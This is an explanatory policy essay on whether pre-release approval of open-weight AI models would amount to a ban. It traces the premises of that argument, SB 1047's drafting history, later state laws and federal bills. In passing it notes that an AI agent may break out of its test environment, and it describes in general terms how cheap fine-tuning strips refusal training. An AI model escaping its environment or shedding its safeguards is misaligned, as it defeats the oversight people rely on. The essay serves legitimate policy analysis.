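# Would pre-release approval of open-weight AI models amount to a ban?

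## The argument that no open model could pass a review

Large AI models consist mostly of weights, the billions of numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run and modify the model. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Examples include Meta's Llama, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. People often call such models "open source", although most come without the data and code used to train them.

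Since 2023, researchers, lawmakers and some AI companies have proposed pre-release approval for powerful models, under which a developer could not release a model until a reviewer found that it met a standard. Critics say this would be a de facto ban on open-weight models, because no such model could pass even though the rule would not forbid them by name. Once weights are public, other people can retrain the model to remove its safety training, and the publisher can neither detect this nor undo it. A reviewer who had to vouch for the model after release would therefore have to reject every open-weight model.

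### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A closed model runs on the developer's servers, and users receive only its answers. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter what goes in and what comes out, and watch accounts for signs of abuse. It can also reverse an update. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model. After an update in April 2025, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face, because removing the file from the site would not affect copies people already had.

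Filters and monitoring run alongside a model, so a user who holds the weights can leave them out. Refusal training is part of the weights, but users can undo it by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. A corrected version reaches only the users who choose to install it. Releasing the weights is also irreversible, whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later.

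The same lack of central control also makes open models useful. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* on behalf of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models. They say that, among other benefits, users can keep sensitive data on their own premises, researchers can study a model's internals, and local developers can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. A de facto ban would remove these benefits for every model it covered.

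### Four kinds of rule that people call approval

Ho (2024), in the *George Washington Law Review*, follows the common practice of sorting American proposals into disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. For open weights, it is more useful to ask what happens to a model that does badly.

Under some rules, a model's release doesn't depend on what a review finds. A law may require developers to give a model to a government body or contractor for testing and receive the results. Developers of open models can do this as easily as developers of closed ones. A law may also require developers to publish a safety report, as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill modelled on them, do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) that the federal bill does not require developers to bring catastrophic risk below any particular level. The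 publisher of an open model could comply by reporting that users can remove its safeguards.

Two other kinds of rule can stop a release. The first is a requirement to pass an assessment, in which a reviewer compares the model with a standard and a model that fails cannot be released. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that mandatory reviews are effective only if they come with a ban on models that fail. The second is a licence, a government permission that a developer must hold before releasing a model and perhaps before training it. Regulators can attach a licence to a company or to an activity, and can revoke it. Revoking a licence shuts down a closed service but only stops the publisher of an open model from making further releases.

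A review can amount to a ban only if developers must pass it or get a licence before release. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as rules that set minimum tests for a product and make a government licence depend at least partly on the results. They doubt that drug regulation transfers easily to AI, in part because the product is hard to define. Open-weight models present this difficulty because the reviewer examines one set of weights, and users may then run thousands of modified versions.

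### Where the argument came from

The dispute goes back to the licensing debate of 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged Congress to create an agency to license AI projects beyond "a certain scale of capabilities", according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest case for a regime of this kind. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in frontier models, those at or near the highest capability of their time, that developers cannot reliably control how people use them, and that the models spread quickly. It discussed licences for wide deployment, though only for the riskiest activities, and suggested that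 licensing the systems of 2023 might be excessive. It called open release a potentially important public good, but said it might be prudent to hold back dangerous capabilities "until safe deployment is demonstrably feasible". It also quoted Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, who wanted the government to be able to say that tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world".

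The machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard began *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) as a critical review of the paper. He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that its owner will not do harm with it. He argues that if the law demands a guarantee, the only way to comply is to offer the public only a narrow, supervised service. An open model trained exactly like an approved closed one "can still never provide the same safety guarantees", because anyone could fine-tune it for a new purpose. Howard's larger fear was that only a few companies and governments would have access to the full models.

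Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that approval would fail to keep dangerous models out of circulation, because malicious developers would ignore the licence and falling costs would bring any given capability within reach of too many people to police. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, had cost less than a million dollars to train, and concluded that licensing would delay the spread of such models by a few years at most. Howard instead argues that approval would keep open models from law-abiding people. Both arguments could be right, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

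### The four premises

Howard's argument, stated in full, has four premises.

1. The reviewer must judge the model as others may modify it, and not only as the developer ships it.
2. Users can remove the safeguards in released weights cheaply.
3. Nobody can put a bound on later misuse or on later gains in capability, and release is irreversible.
4. The standard demands assurance against serious harm.

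Therefore no open-weight model can pass.

Premise 1 has wide support among people who work on open models. Tse and colleagues propose that developers assess what a well-resourced outsider could extract from the weights by fine-tuning, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that a worst-case assessment has to cover malicious fine-tuning. MacCarthy comes closest to rejecting the premise. He grants that users can remove guardrails but argues that a review would still be useful, since open models can also cause harm in ordinary use, for instance when an AI agent breaks out of its test environment. That is a good reason to test open models but a weaker reason to judge them only as shipped, because a model whose safety depended entirely on its refusals would then pass, and anyone could quickly remove those refusals.

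The evidence for premise 2 is strong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse techniques meant to make open models resist misuse. Casper and colleagues report that the best defence tested by outside researchers withstands several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, while even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. However, *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that the same attack worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through the fine-tuning access that its developer offered to customers. The contrast between open and closed models is therefore less sharp than critics of open models sometimes suggest, but it remains, because a closed developer can screen the training data its customers submit or shut down the fine-tuning service.

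The irreversibility claimed in Premise 3 is hardly in doubt, but its claim that later gains have no bound is much more open to challenge. Anderljung and colleagues list several ways people have made finished models more capable, including fine-tuning, connecting a model to a search engine or calculator, and telling it to reason step by step. But they also give a chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions as an example of a model with no severe risk, and they would place no extra limits on a model that was very unlikely to pose severe risks even after substantial enhancement. There is also a limit to what a release can contribute, since someone who must spend nearly as much to modify a weak model as to train a strong one gains little from the weak model's release.

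The argument depends on this premise more than it first appears. Premises 1 and 2 establish only that a reviewer should ignore the safeguards. If the model could not help with a weapon even without them, the only ground for refusing approval is what the model might become.

Premise 4 describes a choice that lawmakers could make differently. Mark and Scher's *Governing AI R&D* (2025) proposes a strict standard, under which developers should release frontier models only when the government can assure the public that they are safe. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) limits its demand to models capable of a serious misuse. To publish the weights of such a model, a developer would have to train it against that misuse and also make it resist fine-tuning towards it. No developer can reliably make a model resist such fine-tuning, so in practice the demand rules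 out the release. Anthropic, which sells closed models, acknowledged in the same document that it was not an impartial actor.

### Three readings of the conclusion

"No open model can pass" can mean three things, and the usual replies are aimed at different ones.

Pre-release approval would ban all open-weight models only if the law covered every model and required something close to a guarantee of safety. Neither Altman nor Anderljung and colleagues proposed such a law in 2023. Closed models could not meet that standard either, since users regularly find prompts that get past their refusals.

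On the threshold reading, approval bans all open models above some line, usually a compute threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. Anderljung and colleagues mention 10^26 operations, probably more than any developer had used by 2023. One reply to this reading is that high thresholds spare most models. This is an objection to premise 4 because it limits whom the standard binds, but it leaves the argument unanswered for every model above the threshold. Its value therefore depends on where the threshold sits and how fast open models approach it.

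On the capability reading, approval bans only open models with dangerous capabilities, meaning the ability to give serious help with mass harm, such as a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. Developers can answer with capability absence, a finding that the model lacks such abilities even after a determined attempt to bring them out, including by fine-tuning. This reply accepts premises 1 and 2 but rejects premise 3, because it holds that testers can estimate what attackers will later achieve closely enough to decide. Tse and colleagues apply this idea in their framework, which would allow full release when the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and "uncensored" or maliciously fine-tuned versions of it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar tiered scheme, in which the degree of openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment.

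Another reply disputes none of the premises and holds that approval is meant to stop the release of some frontier models, as Matheny's remark implies. Few advocates say this so bluntly. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* finds that safety advocates whose proposals are incompatible with open weights present the incompatibility as collateral damage. In July 2026, after reports that US officials might bar American companies from using Chinese open models, Anthropic denied ever seeking a ban on open models as a category. On the capability reading, both descriptions can be accurate, because a rule may allow open models in general and still block the most powerful ones.

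### A simple formula, with invented numbers

Premise 4 becomes easier to discuss with a number in place of the word "assurance". Suppose the reviewer applies this rule:

Approve if R(B) − R₀ < T

R(B) is the risk from the worst version of the model that an attacker could produce with a budget of B. R₀ is the baseline risk from existing tools and models. R(B) − R₀ is the marginal risk of the release, and T is the most marginal risk the reviewer will tolerate. Existing proposals contain similar ideas. Anderljung and colleagues would count a capability as dangerous only if it adds significantly to what people could do without the model, and Tse and colleagues combine worst-case testing with a comparison against existing models. The formula is a simplification, since Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement rather than a calculation.

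The figures below are invented. Risk means the yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack, the attacker has $10,000, and the tolerance is 0.2 percentage points.

| Release (invented figures) | Worst version, R(B) | Baseline, R₀ | Marginal risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, closed | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.1 points | Approve |
| Same model, open | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8 points | Refuse |
| Weaker model, open | 1.15% | 1.0% | 0.15 points | Approve |
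| Weaker model, open, with a margin for later gains | 1.25% | 1.0% | 0.25 points | Refuse |
| Strong model, open, after a near-equal is already public | 1.8% | 1.7% | 0.1 points | Approve |

The first two rows have the same model and the same tolerance. With $10,000, an attacker using the closed service can buy accounts and time to search for prompts that get past the refusals, until the developer notices. An attacker with the open weights can permanently remove the refusals for a small part of that money and spend the rest on computers. The reviewer can therefore approve the closed service and reject the open weights without a special rule against openness.

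The result depends on the tolerance. At zero, the reviewer refuses both the open release and the closed service. Between 0.1 and 0.8 points, the reviewer refuses only the open release, and above 0.8 both pass. The critics' argument that review is a particular problem for open models therefore assumes a standard that closed services can meet.

Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and warn that a capable team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else to download. The relevant budget for removing an open model's safeguards is therefore that of the best-funded group willing to share its work. Running the stripped model is a separate expense, which still prevents many people from using the largest models.

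The two weaker-model rows show how premise 3 affects a borderline case. Testers find a marginal risk of 0.15 points on the day of release, which is acceptable. The reviewer then adds a margin of 0.1 points for techniques that nobody has invented yet, and refuses approval. A closed developer could skip the margin, retest every few months and withdraw the model if the figure rose. The size of the margin is a matter of judgement, and a reviewer who set it high enough would refuse every open model, as in the total reading.

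The last row shows a weakness in the formula. Comparing a model with a baseline makes sense for a single release, but every approved release raises the baseline for the next one. Five releases that each add 0.15 points would all pass, and together they would add 0.75 points, nearly four times the tolerance. Tse and colleagues raise the same concern and advise developers to check periodically whether the cumulative trend should move the threshold. A reviewer could instead fix the baseline at a set date, but would then have to refuse models that add almost nothing to what anyone can already download.

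## California's SB 1047 and the duty to answer for modified models

In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have barred developers from releasing the largest AI models if the models, or versions other people made from them, carried an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Companies, investors and researchers argued for most of that year about whether the bill would end open-weight releases near the frontier, but they were often discussing different versions of it. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve between February and September.

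In its final form, SB 1047 left developers to judge their own models before release, and the state attorney general could sue those who judged badly. Since nobody else had to approve a model first, this was not pre-release approval in the strict sense. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, said in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024) that he had rejected a licence requirement. But a company deciding whether it may lawfully publish weights has to answer the same question a reviewer would ask, and the bill worded that question in terms close to the four premises.

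### From "positive safety determination" to "reasonable care"

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024 as the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*. It applied to "covered models", initially defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others that could be expected to perform as well. Before training one, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which required it to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability, or might come close to having one, after allowing a margin for safety and for later modifications.

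The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March version, lists what counted as hazardous:

- helping to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
- at least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person;
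- threats of comparable severity.

A capability counted only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model.

A developer that could make the determination had little else to do. The bill thus made the absence of a capability a legal status that a model could have. A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but had to secure the weights, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. It tested the model after training and could make the determination then.

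The April text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), renamed the status a "limited duty exemption". Legislators also softened the test in the June 5 version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). A developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model lacked hazardous capabilities, which did not mean full or practical certainty. They also limited the bill to models whose training computation cost more than $100 million. Before training, a developer could claim the exemption for any model no more capable than one already exempt. That would have helped publishers of open weights, because after one company had done the expensive testing, others could have relied on it to release equal or weaker models.

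Legislators dropped the exemption before the month ended. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on June 18, gives two reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that a developer could not train a model without a determination and could not make the determination without training the model. The committee also thought it made little sense to free some models from the whole bill when the bill treated models above the threshold as risky. The Chamber's complaint was overstated, since the June 5 text let developers train without the exemption and test for it afterwards. The committee's own reason was better, but dropping the exemption removed the only provision under which a publisher could have known in advance that it was safe from suit.

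The committee's amendments also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Earlier versions had told them to "refrain from" doing so, which the committee thought might only mean trying not to. Under the amendments, from January 1, 2028, a developer would also have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor before releasing a covered model. This was the closest any version of the bill came to requiring approval. By August the requirement had become a yearly audit that did not delay releases.

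The August amendments, many of which came from Anthropic, replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in American negligence law, which means the care a prudent person would take in the circumstances. In the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a developer had to assess before release whether its model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, the new name for the catastrophes on the earlier list. The developer then had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place, and could not release the model or any derivative of it if an unreasonable risk remained.

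A lab could therefore still argue that its model lacked dangerous capabilities, but it could no longer settle its duties by filing a certificate. If the model could not help with a weapon even after modification, the lab had no unreasonable risk to answer for. But if the attorney general disagreed, the lab would have had to defend its conclusion in court.

### Abilities that appear only after fine-tuning

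Early versions of the bill defined hazardous capability to include abilities that would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model to demonstrate them. Under this definition, even if a model refused every question about pathogens, its developer had to consider what specialists could get out of it after removing the refusals, training it on technical papers and connecting it to other software. The June 5 text required the testing plan to explain how it incorporated such modifications and to give enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

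The final text has no such sentence, because the amendments dropped the term "hazardous capability". It still required the developer's protocol to describe in detail how its tests assessed the risks from "post-training modifications", which it defined to include removing safeguards. This is premise 1, that the reviewer must judge the model as others may modify it.

The final text also allowed tests to account for safeguards "as appropriate". A company selling access could count its filters and account monitoring, but a company publishing weights could hardly count refusals that anyone can train away. This provision would therefore have treated open and closed models differently without mentioning openness, much as the reviewer's formula did for the strong model in the invented table.

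The drafters also addressed the problem of the rising baseline. In the June 5 text, the baseline was a world with no covered models except exempt ones. The final text excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in public, but only if it was available from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. So a dangerous open model already on the internet would not have excused the next one. The rule still had a gap. When the Assembly committee discussed an earlier wording, it recognised that some of what people find online will have come from an advanced AI model, and that nobody may be able to tell.

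### The full-shutdown duty

Critics objected most loudly to the requirement that a developer be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of its model. If that requirement covered copies other people had downloaded, no developer that released its weights could have met it.

Until June 5, the bill's text gave some support to this reading. It defined a full shutdown as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person", without limiting which person. Wiener had written in a May letter that the duty ended when a model left the developer's hands. The bill did lift the duty from any model that earned the exemption, but for other models it did not state this limit as clearly as his letter did.

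The June 5 amendments replaced "a person" with the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. The bill also excluded models obtained under a licence offered to everyone without negotiation, which is how most open weights are licensed. This exclusion was hard to interpret, as the Chamber of Commerce pointed out. The committee then proposed a simpler definition that limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer" but still listed "a covered model" without that limit. The final text applied the limit to both covered models and derivatives.

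After that the objection was wrong, at least for downloaded copies, but people kept making it. Kohler (2024) reports in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that developers would be unwilling to build on models that a shutdown could disable. This was a fair worry about models reached through a company's servers, but that risk already existed without the bill. The final text did leave one way to stop a downloaded model. Companies renting out clusters large enough to train a covered model would have had to be able to shut down a customer's machines, whatever model was running on them. A university using its own computers, or renting a modest number, would not have been affected.

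### Responsibility for derivative models

The clause on derivative models was the more serious problem for open weights, and the amendments changed it much less. Every version of the bill required the developer's assessment to consider harm from modified models that other people made. The drafters had to decide how much someone could change a model before it became that person's responsibility.

SB 1047 at first set no number for how much further training would end the original developer's responsibility for a modified model. By June 5 the threshold was 25 percent of the computation used to train the original. The Assembly committee changed it to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the 10^26 that made a model "covered". In its analysis, the committee doubted that any developer could answer for everything below such a threshold, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible." Using leaked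 and possibly unreliable figures, it estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, was trained on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that models process. OpenAI's guidance suggested that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of the original training.

Legislators added the $10 million threshold in August. A person who fine-tuned a covered model became its new developer only by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million. At 2024 prices, 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, so 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million, and the spending threshold would have mattered only after computing became about three times cheaper. Its purpose was to stop falling prices from turning small firms into regulated developers.

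The $10 million threshold protected people who modify models but did little for people who publish them. Stripping a model's refusals costs tens or hundreds of dollars, so all such modifications fell below the threshold and remained the publisher's responsibility. Wiener told reporters in September that developers were not responsible when someone turned an open model into what was effectively a different one, according to MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024). That was true if the modification cost $40 million, but on the usual reading of the bill, the developer was still responsible if it cost $40.

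The final definition of a derivative also seems to contain a drafting error. It includes copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeds $10 million, so read literally it excludes cheaper fine-tunes. Both supporters and opponents took the clause to mean the opposite, and *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the August text, describes a derivative as a copy or modified version. The literal reading might not have protected a publisher, who also had to consider whether the original model would "materially enable" a critical harm. A model that can give weapons advice after an hour of fine-tuning arguably does.

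### What the critics predicted

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist with a computer science degree, considered the bill's effect on Meta in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. In July 2024 Meta had just published Llama 3.1. The largest version took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which was below the bill's threshold, but the next generation might exceed it. Meta probably cannot stop other people from retraining its models not to refuse requests, so Lee concluded that if Meta also had to vouch for modified versions, its only way to comply might be not to publish the models.

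Lee's argument rests on legal uncertainty as much as on engineering. He accepted that a court might find a release reasonable. A model that helps with a major cyberattack might also help many more people defend their systems, and he was unsure whether a company could count that benefit in its favour. With millions of dollars at stake and several possible readings of the law, a careful lawyer would advise the company to keep the weights private.

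The August amendments answered part of this. Lee was writing when the safety protocol still had to provide "reasonable assurance". The amendments changed the standard to reasonable care, which weighs costs against benefits, as Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* emphasises. Meta could therefore have argued that the defensive uses mattered, but it could not have known in advance whether the argument would succeed.

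Howard (2024) objected in *What policy makers need to know about AI* that the bill would either reach almost no large models or block every large open one.

The reasoning for the first half depends on the bill's definition, which covered systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments". Howard argued that a base model, the product of the long first stage of training, only predicts missing words and influences nothing. The chat model a company builds from it does have an influence, he argued, but the extra training is too small to cross the threshold. On this reading neither model is covered. The reading is strained, because the chat model contains all the base model's training and a court would probably count it. Howard himself added a note that committee staff had told him the definition was meant for whole systems.

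Howard argued that if the bill did cover released models, none could pass. His example was Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese open model that answered a question about detention camps in Xinjiang by calling them a lie invented by people with bad intentions. An outside group fine-tuned it for about 0.03 percent of the original training time, and the new version described the detention of an estimated one million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims. That was less than a hundredth of the training that would have shifted responsibility under the 25 percent rule. He concluded that because anyone can adapt a model to any purpose with so little training, a developer that must show its model is safe before release cannot release it.

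The example is good evidence for premise 2 but weak evidence for premise 3. It shows that a little fine-tuning can change what a model is willing to say. The original model had very likely been trained on text about the camps and had learned not to mention them. The example doesn't show that a similar amount of fine-tuning could teach a model to design a pathogen if it lacked the knowledge. Howard's conclusion holds for a model that has a dangerous ability but refuses to use it. For a model without such an ability, early versions of the bill offered the exemption, and the final version's only test was whether the model was reasonably capable of the harm.

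Howard proposed that the law regulate deployment, meaning the running of a model inside a product, and leave the release of weights alone. He pointed out that a company can build safeguards into a system but not into a file of weights. His proposal would have removed the conflict with open weights. But it would also have placed the duty on whoever runs the model, including the people most likely to cause a catastrophe, who are the least likely to obey.

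Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, a company known for its open image models, wrote *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (2024) after the last amendments. He dropped the shutdown objection and made four others.

He said that developers would have to prevent misuse and modification of their models, which publishers of open weights cannot do. The final text applied this duty to the covered model and to derivatives that the developer controlled. Because it classed an unmodified copy as a derivative, the duty appears not to cover a copy that a stranger has downloaded. He also said that tracing a model's actions back to it would require surveillance, as if a paper company had to monitor what its customers wrote. The text required reasonable care to make actions traceable "to the extent reasonably possible", and very little may be possible for an open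 model.

Brooks also said that a developer would have to guarantee against $500 million in economic losses even after sophisticated attackers had spent $10 million modifying the model. "Guarantee" overstates a duty of reasonable care, and the damage had to come from attacks on critical infrastructure, autonomous criminal conduct or something similarly serious. He was right that the duty extended to modification on that scale, and at 2024 prices the budget was closer to $30 million. The budget matters because a publisher might be able to show that a model is harmless after a $1,000 attack without knowing what a $10 million attack would produce.

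His last objection was that a jury would decide what "reasonable" meant, and only after something had gone wrong. Amending individual clauses could not fix this, because a clearer standard would have had to say which tests were enough, and nobody in 2024 knew. The R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* predicted that open-source AI near the frontier would be phased out gradually. If that had happened, it would probably have been for the reason Brooks and Lee gave, that companies would decide against releases a court might well have allowed. The bill never took effect, so nobody knows how often companies would have done this.

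### What the sponsors answered

In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), Wiener rejected as false the startup incubator and venture capital firm's claim that the shutdown and safety-evaluation rules "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". He explained that the shutdown duty ended when a model left the developer's control, and mentioned an advisory council and a board seat for the open-source community. He did not say how a company could evaluate versions of its model that other people had yet to make.

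Wiener's letter in May had come closer to an answer. He wrote that a developer whose tests showed no extremely hazardous capability was "in the clear". He thought no existing model had such a capability and the next generation probably would not either. A developer that did find one had to install reasonable safeguards before release. He promised to protect open sourcing "in the vast majority of cases", which concedes that there would be exceptions. He named no safeguard for a model with a real hazardous capability that would still work after the weights were published.

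Some supporters were content with that. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," Mowshowitz told Lee. In his guide to the bill, he argued that it could stop a release only if the model would materially enable a catastrophe, the attacker could not have managed it by other means, and the developer could not make the release safe with reasonable care. He thought a company in that position should not publish, and would already be liable under ordinary negligence law if it did. If the bill burdened open models more than closed ones, he wrote, that would be because open models were more dangerous. In a milder version of the point quoted by Kohler, Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who supported the bill, said that open models carry risks of irreversible harm that licence terms banning illegal use do nothing to remedy.

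The argument is sound for the cases it describes, and it amounts to openly accepting the capability reading of the ban. But it doesn't address Lee's worry that companies would abandon releases because they couldn't tell whether they were in one of those cases. Mowshowitz relied on courts to interpret "reasonable" sensibly, but companies would have had to guess, years ahead, how a court would judge a release that had gone badly wrong.

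### One lab under the first and last versions

Suppose a lab trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $150 million and wants to publish the weights. Outside experts spend a month trying to make the model dangerous, including by fine-tuning it. Under both the March version of the bill and the final text, whether the lab could publish the weights depends mostly on what the experts find.

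| What the experts find | March 2024 version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| No serious help with mass harm, even after fine-tuning | The lab certifies a positive safety determination and publishes | The lab publishes, files a compliance statement within 30 days and pays for yearly audits |
| Serious help once they remove the refusals | The lab cannot make the determination. It must prevent misuse of derivatives or keep the weights private | The lab must keep the weights private unless it can bring the risk down to a reasonable level |
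| Some help, with room for disagreement | The lab cannot make the determination, because the model "may come close". It must judge whether an unreasonable risk remains | The lab must judge whether the risk is unreasonable, and a court may later disagree |

Under both versions of the bill, the lab in the first row may publish a model above the threshold, so critics who said that no open model could pass were wrong about this case. The March version gave the lab more certainty at release, while the final version made the finding easier to reach because the lab no longer had to rule out that its model came close to being dangerous.

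In the second row, the lab cannot lawfully publish under either version of the bill, so five months of amendments made almost no difference. Once the model was published, users could remove its refusals, and a terrorist would ignore any prohibitions in the licence. The lab might still sell access through its own servers if filters and monitoring reduced the risk enough.

The wording mattered most in the third row. Under the final text, the attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release. The large fines applied only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the training computation for a first violation, or $15 million for this lab, and 30 percent, or $45 million, for later ones. The lab would also have owed damages, which after a catastrophe would have been far larger than the fines. The court would have compared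 the lab's safety protocol with those of other companies training similar models. Whether a lab published the weights would have depended on how cautious it was and how much it trusted its tests.

### The veto and the laws that followed

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored where people used the models. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for the oversight of "massive corporations".

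Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 without a bar on release. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and a report when they deploy a new model. Deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so these requirements also cover open-weight releases. The law does not block a release because of what these documents contain, but the state can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. A company therefore faces a bar on publishing weights above some level of capability only if it has promised not to publish them.

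New York's RAISE Act, as the state legislature passed it in June 2025, came closer to repeating SB 1047. It prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have raised the same questions for a publisher of weights as SB 1047's release ban. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the rule against deployment and modeled the act on SB 53, with published frameworks and incident reports.

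## Three bills in Congress and what each asks of released weights

On September 29, 2025, two senators introduced a bill that would have the federal government test the largest AI models. Two House bills followed on July 23, 2026. The FRONTIER Act would subject the biggest developers to licensed private assessors and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model. The AI Kill Switch Act would require some companies to be able to shut their models down. None of the three makes a release depend on a reviewer finding that the model meets a standard, so none requires pre-release approval in the strict sense. They could still affect open-weight models, mostly through their definitions.

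None of the bills has become law. The Senate referred its bill, S. 2938, to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that a cosponsor, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. House committees approved 11 AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

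### S. 2938: a duty to take part in testing

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Congress, 2025), sponsored by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Department of Energy would set up a programme of standardised and classified tests, using attackers as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors". Developers would have to take part and hand over what the Secretary of Energy requested, which could include the weights, code and training data. Nobody could deploy a covered system without doing both, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day. The bill's definition of "deploy" expressly includes releasing an open-source system.

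The bill combines government testing with a ban on deployment, but the ban applies only to developers that stay out of the testing programme. Press accounts mistakenly called this approval. The Department would give each participant a report on the risks it found and could recommend ways to contain them. A developer could still publish its weights the day after receiving an alarming report.

An open-weight model could therefore comply. Its developer would have to give the government a file it was about to publish. Premise 4, that the standard demands assurance against serious harm, doesn't apply because the bill sets no standard. The bill partly meets premise 1, that the reviewer must judge the model as others may modify it, because the tests must match or exceed the "jailbreaking" techniques that people would really use to get past a model's refusals. Testers who held the weights could also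 fine-tune the model, though the bill doesn't require it.

The bill leaves two matters unclear that would affect open models, and one is the meaning of "participate". The text sets no deadline for the Department to finish its tests and doesn't specify whether a developer may release a model while they continue. If officials decided that participating includes waiting for results, they could delay a release for months. The delay would apply to open and closed models alike, and nothing in the text would justify making it permanent.

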